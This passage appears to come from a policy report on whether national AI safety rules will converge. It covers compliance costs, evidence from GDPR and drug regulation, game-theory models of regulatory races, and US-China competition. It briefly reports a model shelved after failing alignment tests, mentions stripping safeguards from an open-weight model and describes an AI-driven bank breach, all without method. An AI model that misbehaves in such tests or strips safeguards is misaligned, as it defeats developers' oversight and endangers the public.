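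Delay is harder to estimate. Five tests of four weeks each take 20 weeks if regulators run them one after another and four weeks if they run them at once, so recognizing a single test saves 16 weeks in the first case and none in the second. Recognition can also add delay, because customers in a market that previously required no test would now wait for one, and a backlog at the one institute everyone relies on would hold up the release everywhere.

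The last cost is products that developers never build, or never sell in strict markets. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that overly strict rules in the UK could deny people there AI's benefits without reducing global risks much. A common rule would ease that problem because developers would have fewer lax markets to launch in first, but a bad common rule could stop a product everywhere.

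### Five rulebooks with a shared core

Suppose five markets each impose duties that cost a developer 100 units a year in paperwork and testing. In each market, 60 of those units pay for work that all five require and 40 pay for local extras. A company that sells everywhere and complies separately pays 500. If the regulators accept one set of evidence for the shared part, it pays

$$60 + 5 \times 40 = 260.$$

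Agreement can also make the core more burdensome, because regulators prefer different tests and the easiest compromise is to include them all. The table shows what happens if that burden rises by 50 per cent.

| Arrangement | Company in all five markets | Company in one market |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 500 | 100 |
| Shared core, evidence accepted everywhere | 260 | 100 |
| Heavier core, evidence accepted everywhere | 290 | 130 |
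| Heavier core, each regulator wants its own evidence | 650 | 130 |

The global company still benefits from the heavier core if regulators accept one another's evidence. If they don't, making their rules more alike raises everyone's costs. The company in one market pays 30 units more and saves nothing unless it later expands abroad.

More generally, a company in $n$ markets gains if the new core costs less than $n$ times as much as the old one, since $60k + 40n < 100n$ only when $k < n$. In the example, the global company saves 210 units and each local company loses 30, so the industry saves money only if there are fewer than seven local companies for every global one. A ratio that low seems likely for frontier models, because few companies build them and most of those companies sell internationally. It is much less likely for products like hiring software.

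All of these savings depend on the five markets already enforcing their own duties. If only one of them did so before the agreement, the global company was paying 100, and the heavier core would nearly triple its bill. Alder was in roughly this position earlier, when only one of nine regimes legally required it to test its model.

The 60 units of overlap are invented, though some overlap is real. Three of the four kinds of risk that METR lists for California's law also appear, in broadly the same form, in its list for the EU's Code of Practice. But the same kind of risk can require different work under each, because the EU wants full test results where California accepts a summary.

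### Europe's disputed estimates

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost come from a 2021 dispute over the AI Act. The European Commission had paid researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate the cost of the tasks that the proposed law would create. Their most quoted figure, from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), puts compliance at up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. In its own impact assessment, the Commission calculated a theoretical maximum of around €10,000 per company, because it assumed that companies already followed standard business procedures.

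The biggest gap concerned quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own work. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up and getting one AI product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year to stay compliant. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000. His figure almost exactly matches the top of Renda's range plus one year of compliance costs.

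The reply to Mueller, according to Tech Monitor, was that this would be a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already had such systems under product safety law. CEPS (2021) added that Mueller's cost estimates for small firms were too high and that far less of the economy would count as high-risk than the Center assumed. Mueller agreed that the debate depended on that share, according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (Khari Johnson, WIRED, 2021). Neither side was neutral, since the Commission was defending its own bill and the Center's parent think tank has funders who would have to comply with it.

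Publications still repeat the highest estimates without their original conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance work, repeats both the 17 per cent and the €400,000. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still uses the Center's total for the whole economy in its headline. All these estimates are for high-risk uses such as hiring software, so they are of little use to a frontier developer.

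### What the EU expects to save

The Commission returned to the subject in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials admitted that nobody had reliable figures for the AI Act's compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. They nevertheless estimated that the proposed changes to it would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Between half and three quarters of that came from dropping a duty to train staff about AI. Officials assumed this duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000.

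Their estimate for technical standards is more relevant to convergence. Officials asked companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early how much more they would pay without common standards. They concluded that costs would rise by 34 per cent on average. The average is that low only if the 40 per cent of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57 per cent. The percentages also imply that at most 30 companies answered, and perhaps only 15. Neither average deserves much weight, but an increase is plausible because a company that doesn't know how to comply has to pay for legal advice.

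Sharing a reporting system can save very little on paperwork. The Commission also proposed a single EU portal for reporting cyber incidents, and officials estimated that each report costs a company about €440 in staff time. Filing once instead of twice would halve that. But the EU's database received only 1,340 reports in 2024, so companies would save about €295,000 a year, while the portal would cost €6 million to build and need eight staff to run. The officials have better arguments for the portal, including that separate national portals would cost more and that easier reporting might bring in more reports. There would be far fewer reports about frontier models, so a common AI incident form would have to be justified by what regulators learn from it.

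The European Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of its changes to the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it called the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that some stakeholders disagreed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, that the estimates count savings for businesses but could miss larger losses elsewhere. Any estimate of what convergence saves could have the same flaw, because a cancelled test counts as a saving even if it would have caught a model that later causes harm.

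### Guesses about frontier developers

Estimates for frontier rules are even rougher. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, divides this total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the rate a Californian study used for lawyers, that is about $33,500. If only five companies shared the same total, each would need 1,000 hours and about $100,000.

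Three trade groups told the department that its figure was far too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but that company does not build frontier models. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. They estimated that complying with this rule would take 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year. These estimates give little support to his conclusion that official figures are systematically too low.

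He is more convincing on why such estimates go wrong. When congressional auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on the personal judgment of whoever fills in the form.

Even $815,500 is about 0.16 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for California's full duties. But the estimate covers only reporting. Evaluations, safeguards and security probably cost a frontier developer much more, although it would spend some of that even if no law required it.

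### What regulation did to innovation elsewhere

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. The paper's market model suggests that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, because some of the apps that were never launched would have become hits. However, the study mainly compares the same store before and after the law, and Google was also tightening its own technical rules for apps in 2018.

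Jia, Jin and Wagman had a better comparison group in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), which compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After GDPR took effect, European companies got 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. The study covered only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply the law.

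The GDPR also helped the biggest firms for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers and the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018.

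These results don't apply well to frontier developers. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, and many of those people gave up. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training is unlikely to quit over a safety report. The result on concentration is more worrying. If common duties applied to the companies just behind the frontier, the leaders could absorb the cost more easily and might extend their lead.

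Drug approval would be a closer parallel if AI regulators gained the power to block a model. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) calculated that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after, and attributed most of the fall to the law. But drug research was also getting harder at the time.

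Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, where drug rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So the stricter American law probably did a lot of damage, but a large part of the decline would have happened anyway. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market.

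Drug trials take years, while evaluators can often test a model in weeks. Most AI regulators also have no power to refuse approval. The American experience gives serious reason for concern about a binding common minimum with a veto, but much less about a recognition group that mostly shares test reports.

Rules can also change what companies invent without reducing how much they invent. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, matched companies in the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent, with no sign of a drop in their other patents. AI developers might likewise work more on safeguards and monitoring if rules in several large markets required them. But a carbon price rewards a company for every tonne of emissions it avoids, while a pass-or-fail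 safety test gives a developer no reason to improve after passing.

### Models that came out late

AI itself provides some direct evidence of delay. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned.

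OpenAI set these standards itself, and no regulator ordered the delay. The episode shows that a safety test can delay a large developer's release, and that some of this delay happens without any law. A common rule that matched OpenAI's standards would add little delay at OpenAI and more at a competitor with lower standards. If the test results were accurate, the delay also benefited the public, although it set the company back.

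Suppose Alder earns $50 million a month and its next model would raise that by a fifth. Each month of delay costs it about $10 million in revenue, more than ten times the highest guess for reporting. Regulators who want to limit the burden on frontier developers should therefore worry more about deadlines than about the length of their forms. If a government institute tests the model while Alder runs its own tests, and has to finish by a fixed date, Alder may lose no time.

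Europeans have waited much longer for some AI products because of other laws. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until March 2025, after a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over training data. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed the EU's competition rules. Both companies had an interest in blaming the EU, and neither delay involved tests for dangerous abilities. But the delays show that large companies will hold products back from a rich market when they dislike its rules, which would be harder to do if the other large markets had the same rules.

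### Small firms, open models and poorer countries

A fixed cost is hardest on companies with few sales to spread it over. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a €400,000 quality system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized European firm by 40 per cent. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent. But that turnover is the upper limit of what the EU calls a small firm, and the €400,000 is the disputed figure from 2021. At the original range, setting up a system would take 19 to 33 per cent of one year's profit for such a firm. That is still a large share, and it would be larger for a typical small firm, which earns less.

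Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) found the same pattern under the GDPR. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, they compared companies around the world by how much they sold to the EU. The law cut the profits of exposed companies by about 8 per cent on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice that, while the largest ones showed no significant loss.

Lawmakers usually respond with thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues note that these often exempt some companies to encourage innovation, as California's revenue test does for Alder's smaller rivals. The EU also places some duties on smaller models. According to CSIS, it requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for all general-purpose models above $10^{23}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for full duties. These requirements are much lighter than testing for weapons risks, but a small developer is likely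 to face them first.

A threshold can also discourage companies from growing past it. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. Firms just below the limit were less likely to innovate, and the paper estimates that the rules reduced total innovation in France by 5 to 6 per cent. An AI company with $490 million in revenue probably won't turn down customers to avoid California's safety framework. It might if five large markets all attached heavy duties to the same revenue threshold, which is an argument for phasing duties in.

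Developers who publish their models' weights may earn little from each user, and they can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. If Alder hosts its own model, it might need a few engineers to meet a common duty to watch for misuse after release, but an open-weight developer could comply only by not publishing the weights. The EU exempts many open models from its documentation duties, but not those it considers to carry systemic risk. For open-weight developers, a common minimum could replace monitoring after release with more testing beforehand, which would still be expensive but which they could carry out.

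Recognition could be the only way for a regulator in a poorer country to afford tests. The European Commission's staff estimated that national authorities would need at least 117 people to supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models, compared with 55 if the EU's AI Office did it centrally. The first figure assumes ten people in each of ten countries and one in each of the others, at €60,000 a year per person. Good AI evaluators can earn far more than that in industry. Even EU governments told the Commission that they struggled to find people with the right skills, and a country such as Kenya would find it harder to compete for them.

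Since 2013, the World Health Organization has shared its full assessments of certain medicines with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days and keep the right to refuse approval. Under a similar system for AI, a small country would need a few people who can read a test report properly. It would save money on laboratories but have little say over what the tests measure. CSIS finds that poorer countries were conspicuously absent when today's frontier rules were being developed, so an early common set of rules would probably leave out harms that matter more there, such as weak safeguards in local languages.

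### Would trust and predictable rules raise adoption?

Supporters of regulation reply that people will use AI more if they trust it. Niestadt cites Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the AI Act sets "guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust, and Holst and colleagues, who find that some of its transparency requirements may affect innovation. These arguments are mostly about what the Act could do, since few of its rules had applied for long enough to measure their effects.

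Surveys offer only modest support. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation and only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, but 66 per cent already used it regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a bank, which is responsible for the consequences, than to someone who wants help with an email.

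The case for predictability is stronger. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite a growing number of studies and surveys finding that uncertainty about the AI Act makes companies hesitate to invest. In the Commission's survey of early adopters, 75 per cent named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. Medical devices provide better evidence than complaints like these, which are easy to make.

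Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to US regulators waited about seven months longer for approval than those that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval times fell once regulators published clear guidelines. A published common test could also shorten approval times for AI, especially for developers without large legal departments.

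Companies also seem to benefit from close contact with regulators. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied a British scheme that lets financial start-ups test products under supervision. After entering, start-ups raised about 15 per cent more capital relative to firms that had not entered. Regulators chose which firms got in, so investors may have treated admission as a seal of approval, but a recognised test report would serve roughly the same purpose.

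The EU has recently shown how to lose this advantage. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Parliament voted to postpone some of the Act's obligations only in mid-June, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval at the end of that month. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels merely bought itself time. If a group of countries kept moving its deadlines, developers would learn to wait rather than prepare for the first date.

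## Would competition between countries undo common rules?

Competition could undo common rules if a country gains by being laxer than its rivals and faces no penalty for it. Countries with large markets can impose a penalty by refusing products that don't meet their rules. This gives them leverage over companies that want to sell to them, but much less over a model that anyone can download for free.

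### A game with two countries

Suppose countries A and B each choose between strict and lax rules for frontier models. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict too and 4 by being lax, because its developers release sooner and take some of B's customers. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries choose lax rules and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both were strict.

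Now suppose a strict country admits only models that meet its rules, and losing that market costs a lax outsider 2. A lax A now gets only 2 against a strict B, so A prefers to be strict, and mutual strictness is stable. But mutual laxity is stable too, because there is no strict market for anyone to lose. If A thinks B will be strict with probability $p$, it should be strict when

$$3p > 2p + (1-p),$$

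which means when $p$ is above one half.

A needs less trust that B will be strict when the market it could be excluded from is bigger. If the penalty for exclusion is $c$ instead of 2, the threshold is $1/c$, so a penalty of 4 would persuade A even if it thought B had only a 30 per cent chance of being strict. A penalty of 1 or less would not persuade A even if it were certain that B would be strict.

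Closing a market also hurts the country that closes it, since its hospitals and companies lose access to the product. If this lowers the strict country's payoff by 1, A has to be two-thirds sure that B will choose strict rules before it does the same. A might also doubt that B would carry out a threat that hurts B itself. A law that automatically bars untested models is more credible than a minister's warning.

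Countries also make this choice repeatedly. Even with no market to lose, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round if its partner responds by staying lax for good. Breaking the agreement therefore leaves the country worse off unless it cares little about the future or can cheat unnoticed for a long time. Shared test results and incident reports would make cheating easier to notice.

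### What models of AI races depend on

The 4 for a lax country is the most doubtful number in the table, because a country that skips testing also endangers its own people. Suppose, leaving market access aside, that each lax country adds a risk of a worldwide accident that lowers both countries' payoffs by $h$. A then gets 3 by being strict and $4-h$ by being lax if its partner is strict. It gets $-h$ by being strict and $1-2h$ by being lax if its partner is lax. When $h$ is above 1, A does better with strict rules in both cases, even without a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

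Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more detailed race between two companies. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than full speed. In one pattern of play, the company behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. The paper suggests its results might also apply to the United States and China. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises the model, a permanent race is possible when risk is low but not when it is high.

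These models differ on whether openness helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, presumably because neither side can tell whether the other has paused. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's abilities. Their race happens only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety and no later round to worry about. If real competition is more like their model, common documentation could make the race worse by showing each country how close its rival is.

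Other results depend on assumptions about safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as two identical players. A wait of length $\tau$ achieves a share $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of the possible safety improvement, where $\lambda$ is the speed at which researchers learn. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 a year, a one-year wait would achieve 39 per cent of the improvement and a 30-day wait about 4 per cent. But the basic model fixes $\lambda$ at the same value for both countries. Shared testing might raise $\lambda$, and a short wait would then achieve more than the model predicts.

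People in experiments behave somewhat like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Governments have more at stake than experiment participants, but the result suggests that the country that is behind, currently China, will be harder to persuade to accept common rules.

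### Delaware and California

American states offer a well-known example of each outcome. New Jersey attracted large companies in the 1890s with permissive corporate law. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson secured stricter laws, and companies began to incorporate in Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's older rules. New Jersey repealed most of the new laws within a few years, but the companies did not return. Delaware is now the legal home of about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies.

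William Cary, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called this a race for the bottom in 1974. Managers choose where to incorporate, so he thought states were competing to please them at the expense of shareholders. Romano, the critic of uniform financial rules, argues the opposite, because investors would pay less for companies governed by bad law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. In 2004, Guhan Subramanian found that the advantage existed only for small companies and had disappeared after 1996. Companies clearly moved to the more permissive state, but the evidence that this hurt shareholders is much weaker.

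David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) described a race towards stricter rules, which he named the California effect. US law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states could. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 it moved the national limits towards them. German carmakers that already met the American limits then had a reason to support stricter limits in Europe.

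Whether competition undoes a common rule depends mainly on whether companies can escape the rule by moving. A company incorporated in Delaware can operate in all 50 states because the others accept Delaware's law on a company's internal governance. But a car sold in California has to meet California's emissions limits wherever its maker is based.

Delaware's position therefore depends on something close to mutual recognition, which should worry anyone designing a recognition group. If every member accepts every other member's test reports, Alder can take its model to the institute with the easiest test. An institute that relied on testing fees might compete for Alder's business. The group could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for tests and choosing which institute tests each model.

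California's method also works better on products than on how companies make them. The state could measure a car's exhaust but had little say over pollution from a factory in Japan. Similarly, a regulator can test a model for dangerous abilities wherever the developer trained it. Risks from a developer's internal use of a model are harder to check, though a regulator can demand documents about them as a condition of sale.

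### Washington and Beijing

American states have not raced to loosen their AI rules, even though the federal government has pressed them to. According to CSIS, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with onerous rules. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws. New York and Illinois still adopted their own.

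The administration's main concern is competition with China. CSIS writes that the administration has focused on making sure the United States wins the global AI race. In the game's terms, it fears that the United States will be the only strict country and get 0.

A federal law could therefore remove the strictest markets inside the United States. Congress and President Trump did something similar with cars in June 2025, when they revoked California's permission to enforce its newest vehicle rules. California sued. AI politics may now be moving the other way. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think Democratic control of both chambers from January could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

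The export directive of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fits the game less well, because the US government restricted its own industry without getting anything from China. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

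Rivalry with China does not always make the US government lax, but a government that acts alone and changes its mind within three weeks does little to support common rules. Chatham House points out that restricting foreign access also shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes, which a recognition group would need for evidence.

The directive may also have encouraged other countries to build their own models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the directive to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which sent foreign customers looking for non-American suppliers. He counts about 135 sovereign AI projects in some 46 countries, though many must have begun before June. More developers could speed up the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in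 which developers put a larger share of their resources into speed when the same total is split among more of them.

China and the United States share some fears about AI. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks on which governments increasingly agree.

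A lasting agreement looks easier to reach on biological weapons than on hacking. Neither government gains if a terrorist can design a pathogen, so $h$ is high for both. But governments want hacking ability for themselves. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A test showing that a model is very good at breaking into networks could therefore give a government reason both to block its release and to want it.

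### What a 30-day wait would mean

Opponents of strict rules often argue that if American developers have to wait for test results and Chinese ones don't, the Americans will lose part of their lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that lead as the time since a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January.

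The table shows how much of each lead would remain if closed models had come out later and open-weight models had not.

| Measure of the lead | No wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out | 64 days | 34 days | Kimi leads by 26 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | 93 days | 63 days | 3 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January | About 120 days | About 90 days | About 30 days |

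A 30-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and a 90-day wait could use up all of it. Chatham House reports that the White House originally considered 90 days for its voluntary testing scheme and cut this to 30 after lobbying. These figures lend some support to the companies' objection to the longer wait.

But the loss doesn't build up if Alder works on its next model while evaluators test the current one. Every release comes out 30 days late, so the lead shrinks by 30 days only once. If Alder stopped development during each test, four releases a year would set it back 120 days, and it would lose a three-month lead within a year. A rule that delays release therefore reduces a lead much less than one that pauses development.

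The table probably also overstates the loss. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a wait before release would not reduce that private lead. The wait might also slow followers. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. If Chinese progress depends partly on such copying, a later American release would delay the Chinese copy. The two Republican chairmen behind the report want tougher policy towards China, but their accusation weakens the argument that China gains a day for every day an American release is delayed.

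### Models with no seller

The two committees found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good. Customers don't seem to choose them for coming out a few weeks sooner. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

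Freely published models are a serious problem for conditional market access, which assumes that developers want to sell in the regulator's market. If a company refuses a test, the regulator can bar its product. But a developer that publishes a model's weights and earns nothing from that market loses no revenue if the regulator objects.

Export controls have the same gap. After the June directive, CEPA predicted that Chinese systems, which the controls could not restrict, would match Fable 5 within months. The prediction held by Raschka's measure, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 less than five months after Fable 5's release.

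The dangerous abilities are spreading too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

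South Korea is one of the few countries with a binding law on frontier models. Yet in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of its largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the committees cite. Fully enforcing that law would not have stopped someone from downloading the tool. The attack is the best evidence that outsiders can undo common rules, at least for deliberate misuse.

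Rules are much easier to enforce against ordinary businesses than against attackers. Airbnb, for example, has offices, customers and assets, so a regulator could require it to use only models that have passed the common test. Enforcement would still be difficult because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it on inside other products. The rule would also need a transition period, since DoorDash estimates that replacing one embedded model could take six months.

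Liability law can put similar pressure on businesses without a new AI regulator. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can often claim against the importer instead. The directive exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable. A European company that could be liable in this way has good reason to ask for test results before it downloads a model.

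But the directive compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury and damaged property, so a bank couldn't use it to recover the cost of a breach. It also applies only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Foreign regulators may also gain leverage over open-weight developers that start charging foreign customers, because they can threaten that revenue. The committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

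### A group without Washington or Beijing

The policy researcher Anton Leicht makes the sceptical case, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. He argues that enforcement of the EU's AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that international agreements cannot bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. He thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI models, because trying to constrain the models' development is now counterproductive.

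A developer's own accounts suggest that a group would have more influence than this. Suppose Alder, an American developer, earns $600 million a year, a quarter of it ($150 million) from a recognition group. It releases four models a year, and delaying each by a month costs it $10 million in revenue worldwide. If the group requires a test only before release in its own markets, Alder's cheapest choice is to release everywhere else first. The delay then affects only a quarter of its revenue and costs about $10 million a year, but the rest of the world gets untested models.

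The group could instead admit only models that their developers tested before releasing them anywhere. Alder would then lose $40 million a year by waiting and $150 million by leaving, so it would wait. It would leave only if the group supplied less than about 7 per cent of its revenue. These estimates leave out the cost of the tests and treat revenue as profit, but a group that included the EU, Japan and Britain would probably supply well over 7 per cent of most large American developers' revenue.

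A group that tried to shut out an American developer could lose more than that developer's product, because Washington could retaliate. This makes the group's threat less believable. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The June directive showed how quickly Washington could cut off the EU's access to a model. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent.

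Leicht is therefore probably right that a group of countries would struggle in an open fight with the US government, but the group might not need to fight. American developers already have to follow the EU's rules to sell there, and several asked the G7 for common standards. The group could offer them one test in place of several in return for complying, and the US government would have less reason to defend a company that preferred to comply.

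Chinese open-weight developers have less to lose directly, but the committees quote a Chinese government instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Publishing untested weights would work against that aim if Europe, Japan and Britain banned companies from building products on untested models. That might persuade Beijing to have its developers' models tested, even if the developers earn nothing abroad. The test would have to come before the developer published the weights, because the ban would not stop an attacker from using a model that is already public.

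## How likely is convergence, and what would show it coming?

Common wording already exists. A recognition group by the end of 2030 is possible but unlikely, with perhaps a 25% chance, and a binding common minimum by 2031 has at most a few percent chance. These are rough estimates based on forecasts of narrower events and on how long other international rules took, because we found no published forecast of any of the three versions.

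### What the scenario exercises assume

Several organisations have published scenarios that deal with international rules on AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, for use across the British government. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five, each with two endings. The OECD (2024) used four at a meeting on the future of global AI governance. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, presents five from a workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025.

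| Exercise | Method | Axes | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Expert workshops, then a check of which outcomes fit together | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, global co-operation | Shared safety standards in one scenario |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions about the future, with feedback from 20 experts | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several | A treaty in one ending, matching national bans in another |
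| OECD, 2024 | Evidence review and consultation | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Global governance achieves both aims, one or neither |
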